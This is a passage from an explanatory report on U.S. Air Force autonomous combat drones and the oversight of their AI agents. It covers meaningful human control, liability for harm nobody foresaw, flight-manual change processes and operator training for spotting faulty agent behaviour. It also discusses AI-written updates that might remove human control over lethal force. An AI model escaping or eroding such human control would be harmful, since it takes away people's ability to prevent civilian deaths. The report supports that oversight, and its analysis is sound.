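Annett and Giordano also describe Directive 3000.09 as requiring human involvement in any lethal use of AI, but the directive allows autonomous weapons after review. They fairly criticize it for not explaining how people should be involved, though Search would put guidance for operators in a manual instead.

### A binding rule of meaningful human control

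Campaigners want a treaty that requires meaningful human control over every use of force. They generally use the term to mean that a person understands the target and its surroundings, has time to think, and can stop the attack. The pilot's approval in the tanker example would probably not meet this standard, because the pilot knew almost nothing about the second aircraft and had no time to learn more. It might still count as "appropriate" judgement under the directive.

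One argument for a treaty is that national policy changes too easily. A single presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon three months to rewrite the directive, and the deputy secretary can already waive the review it requires. Another is that air forces want to remove people from decisions partly because they expect the enemy to do so, and a rule binding both sides would weaken that reason. Many campaigners also think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called such weapons "morally repugnant" and wants a ban.

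The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, reports that 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2025. The group works by consensus, so the statement was not binding.

A treaty could influence militaries even if inspectors could not verify compliance. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without any inspections, and the ban still gives militaries a reason not to buy or train with them. Inspections might not work for CCAs because two aircraft could differ only in a software setting that controls whether they wait for approval, and a technician could change it in minutes. The treaty's wording may be a greater problem. According to British doctrine quoted in The Cove, meaningful human control comes from "context-appropriate human involvement", which is hardly stricter than the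 American standard. A treaty would have to specify what information, time and power to intervene the person must have.

### Who answers for an action nobody foresaw

Suppose the pilot approves the shot and the missile hits the unidentified aircraft, which turns out to be a civilian transport. Nobody had foreseen that the agent would request a launch from that side. At least four groups of people made decisions that led to the deaths.

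| | What they decided | What would put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | To approve the shot | The display made the danger clear, and there was time to act on it |
| Commander | To send this agent, with these limits and a busy pilot | They knew, or should have known, that the agent took such positions |
| Tester | To certify the agent for attacks | They never tried a launch with another aircraft behind the target, or ignored the results |
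| Manufacturer | How to train the agent, and what the display would show | They hid a defect, or missed one that reasonable care would have revealed |

The operator is the easiest person to blame but may deserve it least, because the agent's route limited the information the operator had. The operator would probably not be criminally liable, since war crimes usually require more than an honest mistake. A military could still discipline the operator for carelessness.

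Commanders are legally responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. This rule fits an agent badly because software cannot commit a crime. It is simpler to hold commanders accountable for their own decision to use the agent in a particular place with a particular pilot. Even then, somebody has to identify the right commander. A November 2026 Pentagon memo set October 2027 as the target for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The 2023 directive assigns design, testing and training mainly to the military departments and Special Operations Command, so an update would need to specify which of these duties the new command takes over.

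What a commander should have known depends partly on whether anyone collects data after the aircraft enters service. The directive requires monitoring, but it may be inconsistent in practice. In a congressional watchdog's survey of ten military AI projects, three of the ten officials who answered did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

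Testers can protect themselves by stating exactly which conditions their evidence covers. If their certificate excludes launches with a second aircraft nearby and the commander orders such a launch anyway, much of the blame shifts to the commander.

Manufacturers have a strong legal defence in the United States. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how this defence would apply to a trained agent. The government may have specified that the agent should intercept aircraft, but nobody specified that it should approach them from the side. When different companies supply the airframe, the agent and the missile, each could also blame the interface with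 the others' products.

### Feasible precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When choosing weapons and methods, they must take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

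"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking military needs into account. In the tanker example, a second look was feasible at the start but not after 240 seconds. If investigators considered only the final minute, they might conclude that the pilot did everything possible. The duty also applies to the mission's planners, who could easily have forbidden launches with an unidentified aircraft in the missile's view, or required the agent to report before choosing a slow route.

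Planners may not have predicted this particular approach, but they knew that the agent would choose its own positions and that a missile can hit the wrong aircraft. They could therefore foresee this kind of accident, if not its details, so "nobody foresaw it" is a weak excuse. The duty to cancel an attack also matters for planning, because nobody can cancel an attack by an aircraft that has lost its link.

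### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some deaths caused by truly autonomous weapons. He starts from the claim that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers cannot fairly be blamed if they warned that the weapon might act unpredictably. The commander cannot fairly be blamed if the weapon's own choices, rather than the orders, determined whom it killed. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

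A common argument is that commanders accept responsibility when they choose to take a risk. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for it even though nobody can predict where each shell will land. Sparrow considered this comparison and thought that holding the commander responsible would become unfair as weapons made more of their own decisions. Shells scatter in a known pattern, but an agent's errors may follow no pattern that anyone has measured. This suggests that a commander can fairly answer for an agent with a measured failure rate in known conditions, but less fairly for one that superiors supplied with a promise that it worked. In the second case, the superiors who approved the agent should answer for that promise.

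The gap is also narrower for a semi-autonomous CCA than for the weapons Sparrow considered, since a person still selects each target. It remains for harm caused by the agent's choice of position or timing. Several people may each have contributed a little to that harm without any of them having done enough wrong to deserve punishment. This happens with crewed weapons too. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, no member of the crew faced criminal charges, but the US government eventually compensated the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

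States can pay for harm, and order changes to prevent a repeat, without proving that an individual was guilty. This will not satisfy people who think justice requires a culprit. It would also work badly if compensation became routine and let everyone involved avoid scrutiny. To prevent that, investigators would need the agent's sensor data, its launch request and exactly what the pilot's display showed, so the military would have to save these records on every flight.

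## Manuals, training and the approval of changes

After an accident, investigators go through the aircraft's records and also check whether its crew followed the rules. The Air Force is still writing those rules for CCAs. Search, who has seen the drafts, complains that no existing guidance teaches an operator to judge whether an agent that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken".

### The rules for a flight today

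Air Force crews work under several layers of written rules. Each aircraft type normally has a lead command, the part of the service that manages the aircraft's requirements and writes its operating rules.

| Publication | What it covers | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|
| Service-wide flying rules | Minimum standards for all aircraft except small drones | Air Force headquarters |
| Three volumes for each aircraft type | Crew training, crew evaluation and operating procedures | The lead command, if headquarters does not object; headquarters itself if several commands fly the type |
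| Flight manual for each aircraft type | Checklists, emergency procedures and performance figures | The flight manual manager in the office that buys and supports the aircraft |
| Unit procedures | Local matters | The unit, which needs permission from above to relax a rule |

Fuel guidance illustrates how the layers fit together. The service-wide rules set a minimum reserve, and the volumes for an aircraft type can set a larger one. The flight manual gives the rate at which that aircraft burns fuel, and a unit can list nearby airfields where its pilots should land if they run low.

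Under the U.S. Air Force's *Flight Operations* (2022), the volumes for an aircraft type must be at least as restrictive as the service-wide rules. But in an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may break any rule as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must then tell a supervisor or commander and normally write a detailed record within 24 hours.

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Flight Manuals Program* (2019), anyone who wants to change a flight manual submits a form through their unit to its command. The other commands that fly the aircraft have 30 days to comment. Only the flight manual manager can then make the change, usually after engineers have reviewed it. Editing, printing and distribution may take another 120 days. A squadron can't bypass this process by putting new instructions in the file its pilots read before flying.

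The process is much faster for dangerous errors. A command has 48 hours to forward an emergency request, and the manager has 60 hours to announce a decision, so the process should take at most four and a half days. Commands can also grant temporary waivers.

### What the Air Force is writing for CCAs

Search writes that Air Force headquarters is changing its flying publications to accommodate these aircraft, and that Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA manuals. He has reviewed the drafts and claims they leave a gap, but the public knows of them only through his essay, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

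The drafts probably cover training, evaluation and operations, because the U.S. Air Force's *Aircrew Training, Standardization/Evaluation, and General Operations Structure* (2022) requires a volume on each. Search mentions a single set, which suggests that the FQ-42A and FQ-44A will share it. Lead commands may already combine manuals for aircraft with similar procedures.

Air Combat Command's *BQM-167A—Operations Procedures* (2025) is a public example of such a volume, covering a target drone in 17 pages. A CCA volume would have to cover much more, including how crewed fighters and CCAs fly together.

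Some of the service-wide rules also fit CCAs badly. The 2022 edition requires the control station of an uncrewed aircraft to be able to show the aircraft's attitude, altitude and airspeed at all times. This makes sense for a crew flying an MQ-9. But if a tablet in an F-22 counts as a control station, it would have to be able to show the same figures for a CCA that the pilot is not flying, even though the pilot may want a simpler display.

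The rules also assume that each aircraft has a pilot in command, who can delegate a task but remains responsible for complying with them. For a CCA, the pilot in command could be the fighter pilot who sends it an order every five minutes or someone at a ground station who can watch it continuously. The manuals will have to specify which of them it is, and when responsibility passes from one to the other.

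### The Experimental Operations Unit

Much of the practical knowledge for these manuals should come from Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit. It began as a detachment in 2023. In June 2025 the Air Force raised it to the equivalent of a squadron at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Activates Experimental Operations Unit for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2025). The unit planned to test ideas in simulators at Nellis and then check the results in live flights, according to a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service.

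The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in the spring of 2026, in which the unit flew the YFQ-44A and crews refined procedures for deploying the aircraft and keeping it flying. The Air Force combined the powers of its test and combat commands to let operators fly it unusually early. Col. Helfrich said that an "85% solution" in a warfighter's hands was far better than a perfect one that never arrived. An incomplete manual could also be worth issuing, unless it leaves out how to avoid other aircraft.

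In July the unit took the YFQ-44A to Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada, to practise Agile Combat Employment, in which aircraft operate from scattered bases so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in one place. MQ-9s are based at Creech (The Aviationist, *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB*, 2026).

The unit's work includes developing tactics, which the Air Force publishes for each aircraft type as advice rather than binding rules. The unit could therefore tell operators which odd turns to expect without waiting for a change to a flight manual. But this advice cannot give anyone permission to accept a risk, which is a large part of what Search calls for.

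### What the agent manual would contain

Search's agent manual would cover agents in every type of aircraft. It would give the probability of failure at tasks such as timing a weapon release, adjusted for how many orders the operator has time to send. It would also explain what operators are responsible for as conditions change. Combat aircrews would have the final say over its contents.

He wants to match the manual's approvals to these risks but gives no risk levels. Suppose an operator could accept a task with up to a 1% chance of failure, and a mission commander had to approve anything above that, up to 5%. Under the invented reliability figures from earlier, an operator on the ground could accept tracking a vehicle in a rectangular area, which has a 0.5% chance of failure. A busy fighter pilot giving the same order to the same agent would need the mission commander's approval, because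 the missing orders raise the chance of failure to 4.4%.

Such levels would also have to reflect the possible harm. A 3% chance of leaving the patrol area may be acceptable over empty desert but not beside an airliner route.

The Air Force already approves some kinds of flying task by task. Commands must approve and train crews for certain bad-weather landings, and approval for one kind does not allow a crew to fly another. An agent manual would apply similar task-by-task approval to software.

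### How good the precedents are

Search compares his proposal to the manuals for flight testing and for aeromedical evacuation (flying patients to hospital), each of which covers several kinds of aircraft. He says headquarters owns these manuals, but the 2022 instruction on publications assigns the flight-test set to Air Force Materiel Command, which does most of that testing. The flight-test precedent therefore supports a manual run by the people who do the work, with headquarters overseeing it.

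Flight testing is a weaker precedent for leaving out aircraft-specific instructions. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-2FTV3 Publication Summary*, which describes an older edition of the test manual, lists attachments with operating procedures for particular aircraft types. Even test crews, who share a mission and a way of working, needed separate procedures for their aircraft.

The Air Force also has a manual for small drones, *Group(s) 1 and 2 Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which Search does not mention. The manual groups these drones by size, but it requires the crew of a larger aircraft that launches one in flight to follow the larger aircraft's manual. An F-22 pilot who directs a CCA might likewise need both new pages in the F-22's manuals and an agent manual.

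The service may not need a new type of publication, because its rules already allow a set of volumes for an aircrew specialty instead of an aircraft type. Supervision of agents could become such a specialty. But Search expects maintainers, who are not normally aircrew, to control the aircraft at times, perhaps to move it on the ground. A manual for an aircrew specialty might not apply to them.

### The alternatives Search rejects

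Senior leaders could order units to use the aircraft in a certain way. Search objects that the people who fight should decide what is valuable. The strongest argument for orders is that they are fast and make responsibility clear, since a general who accepts a risk in writing cannot easily blame a captain later. Jensen said his unit was working at a "risk tolerance accepted by the USAF's most senior leaders", so decisions from the top already make the experiments possible. Orders are less useful for telling an operator whether to stop a particular turn.

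Aircraft manuals could instead include a broad instruction such as "expect the unexpected". No software update would make it out of date, but Search argues that it is too vague to be worth printing. The service-wide rules already tell pilots to use sound judgement where nothing more specific applies, and this works because pilots have years of shared training. New CCA operators do not yet have equivalent experience with agents, and after an accident it would be very hard to say whether they had followed the manual's instruction.

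The Pentagon could also put the guidance in Directive 3000.09. Search says the directive is the wrong place for such fine detail, and this is true of any detail that might change with each software version. But the directive binds every service, while an Air Force manual would not bind a Navy pilot who takes over an Air Force CCA. The rewrite that Trump ordered could add one sentence requiring the services to agree on guidance for supervising agents, and leave the details to a manual.

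### One update under both systems

Helfrich told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that he wants to be able to update mission autonomy overnight or between flights. Suppose an overnight update changes what agents do when a corner of their patrol area closes. The old version flew the aircraft across the area, past the tip of the closed corner. The new version keeps them at least 8 km from closed airspace. Their sensors reach only 5 km to either side, so a strip 3 km wide goes unwatched.

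The next morning, an operator sees the aircraft turn away well before the closed corner and suspects a fault. She overrides the turn, later learns that it was intended, and asks for a note in the flight manual. The request is routine because nobody is in danger. The comment period and production can take 150 days, or longer if the manager holds the request for the next review conference. If the software changed every two weeks, the Air Force would have installed ten more versions in those 150 days. The two CCA designs may have separate flight manuals, and each would need the change.

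The command could put the note in its operating volume instead, but it would have to consult the other commands involved, its own lawyers and headquarters. The 2022 instruction no longer gives even a notional timetable for this. According to Search, the likely outcomes under present guidance are a change at Air Force level, an amendment to an aircraft manual, or "no fix at all". Squadron members would probably tell each other about the new behaviour, but an operator at another base might not hear of it.

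With an agent manual, testers could run the new version in simulators before its release and write an entry for "boundary avoidance, closed corner". The entry would describe the wider turn, warn about the unwatched strip and give the new failure rate, and operators could receive it with the software. One entry could serve both aircraft if they ran the same agent, but Hivemind and Sidekick would need separate ones because they may treat the corner differently.

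The operator would learn within a day what now takes months to publish. But the faster route could skip the engineers who review flight manuals. If the new version makes more hard turns and burns 10% more fuel, the operators who approve the boundary entry may notice only that the aircraft stays further from closed airspace, while an engineer might see that the fuel figures in the flight manual are no longer correct. The other commands would also lose their 30 days to object.

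The separate flight software should stop an update from making the aircraft crash, but it doesn't prevent the aircraft from running short of fuel if nobody has corrected the planning figures. The Air Force could keep most of the speed of its updates by requiring an engineer's signature only when simulator tests show that an update changes the aircraft's fuel use, airspeed, hard turning or distance from other aircraft.

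Another member of the panel suggested that the need for review might grow if AI tools write the updates. Helfrich replied that the Air Force was starting to use such tools. He added that a human must still decide whether to use lethal force, so the service had to make sure that AI-written updates did not remove the human from that decision.

### Weaknesses of a shared manual

An agent may perform differently in an aircraft that is faster or has a weaker sensor. A shared manual could cover these differences in an appendix for each aircraft, but someone would have to keep every appendix up to date, which is the work Search aims to avoid. The saving in work would be modest at first, with only two CCA designs in production, but would grow if the same agents later flew in many more aircraft.

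Search says that manuals for a mission can authorise risks that aircraft manuals do not. Under the 2019 rules, though, the flight manual takes precedence over any source with conflicting data. If a CCA's flight manual told operators to treat an uncommanded turn as a malfunction, and the agent manual told them to let some of these turns continue, the flight manual would probably apply. The Air Force would have to decide which manual takes precedence before operators could rely on the agent manual.

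The probabilities may not exist when operators need them, especially just after an overnight update. The manual would then need a default, such as treating the agent as unproven at any task the update affected. Without a default, people would be tempted to keep using the old probabilities.

Operators could also misread a correct number. In the earlier example, faults occurred in 1% of task segments but caused 15% of surprises. A pilot under attack could easily confuse the two figures and ignore a turn that deserved attention. Simple rules agreed before takeoff would be safer than raw numbers. Search seems to expect rules like these, since he wants instructors to use the manual to teach instinctive decisions.

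The last problem is who writes the manual. Combat aircrews know which behaviour is useful, and those who fly beside CCAs have a strong reason to care about collisions. But a squadron under pressure to show results could accept a risk that falls mainly on others, such as airline passengers or a tanker crew. Headquarters can block an operating volume, and the lead command cannot overrule it. An agent manual could keep that safeguard if operators chose the behaviour they want and an independent safety office set the highest acceptable risk to outsiders.

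### Training operators

Flight leads already know how to brief a task, watch a wingman's fuel and divide their attention during a fight. They would have to stop assuming that a wingman will use common sense to fill gaps in an order. MQ-9 crews are used to a delayed picture and to planning for a lost link, but they are also used to steering the aircraft themselves. Helfrich described what may be a similar habit among the operators who tried the CCA tablet. At first they asked for more and more information because they wanted to be the aircraft's pilot, but once they were used to it, they wanted to see less.

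That change is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the operators had learned when to trust the aircraft, because they might have stopped looking at information that would have revealed a fault. An instructor could test this by hiding a fault in a simulated flight and checking whether they asked for the data that would reveal it.

Search's comparison with a dog handler points to other useful skills. Handlers give short, consistent commands, learn one animal's habits and notice early signs that something is wrong. They also have to judge an animal that can't explain itself. The comparison fails after a software update, which can change a system's behavior more suddenly than a dog's habits change. An operator who relied on months of experience with the old version could then be badly misled.

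Simulators can show trainees two unexpected actions that look the same from the cockpit, one sound and one caused by a fault. In one run, a CCA turns away from an enemy to cut it off later. In another, it makes the same turn because its position data is wrong. The trainee has 20 seconds to decide and can ask for one piece of information, such as the planned route or the state of the sensors. Afterwards, the instructor replays the agent's inputs to show what caused the turn.

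If half the surprises in training were faults but only 15% of those in service were, trainees would learn to override too often. At the 15% rate, however, a trainee would have to see about 130 surprises to meet 20 faults. Instructors could start with an even mix to teach the signs of a fault and finish with a realistic one. They should also record missed faults separately from sound actions the trainee cancelled, because a single score might not reveal that a trainee overrides everything.

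Some of the faults should come from real flights, since trainees who see only faults that instructors invented may learn to recognise the instructors' habits. The Experimental Operations Unit is well placed to collect such cases. After each update, operators could also fly a few short scenarios that show what has changed. This would probably prepare them better than reading a new entry.

According to Search, existing manuals teach operators to supervise agents only by approving or vetoing the results of pre-programmed rules. The U.S. Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* describes a doctrine note that gives Airmen a basic understanding of what AI can and cannot do, with CCAs as one example. Small-drone operators who join a new unit must make at least one local flight under an instructor's supervision. Both measures are sensible, but neither would show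 whether an operator can distinguish a clever turn by the aircraft from a malfunction.

People who never direct a CCA will need training too. In Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, a panel argued that everyone who shares airspace with CCAs has to trust them, because every flight in a large strike depends on the CCAs staying in their assigned airspace. A tanker crew, for example, would have to know how a CCA behaves when it loses its link, and whom to call if the aircraft comes too close.

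### Who might own the rules

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Vincent reports that creating it requires legislation. The memo of 30 November set deadlines of 4 December for directing the services on career fields in robotics, 31 December for conferring with Congress about the command's powers, and 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate whatever powers he already has if Congress does not act.

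The services will also set up their own component commands, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Hegseth had already ordered the creation of a manager position for unmanned systems that would report directly to senior leadership, Williams wrote in July in *Under new management* (2026).

None of these announcements assigns the CCA manuals to the new command. The command's approved mission emphasizes unmanned systems cheap enough to build in large numbers, so its leaders may concentrate on small drones and leave combat jets to the Air Force. Air Combat Command would then probably keep the three volumes and could write an agent manual itself.

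If the new command takes on CCAs, it would be a natural owner for a manual shared by all the services, so that a Navy pilot and an Air Force pilot could follow the same rules when one hands a CCA to the other. The robotics career fields could also change who the operators are, and a specialist who supervises agents full time would need different training from a fighter pilot who does it alongside other tasks. But the command's mission is to field unmanned systems rapidly, which could make it impatient with slow safety reviews. If it both wrote the manual and set the acceptable level of risk, it would have the same conflict of interest as a squadron under pressure to show results, and its decisions would affect far more aircraft.
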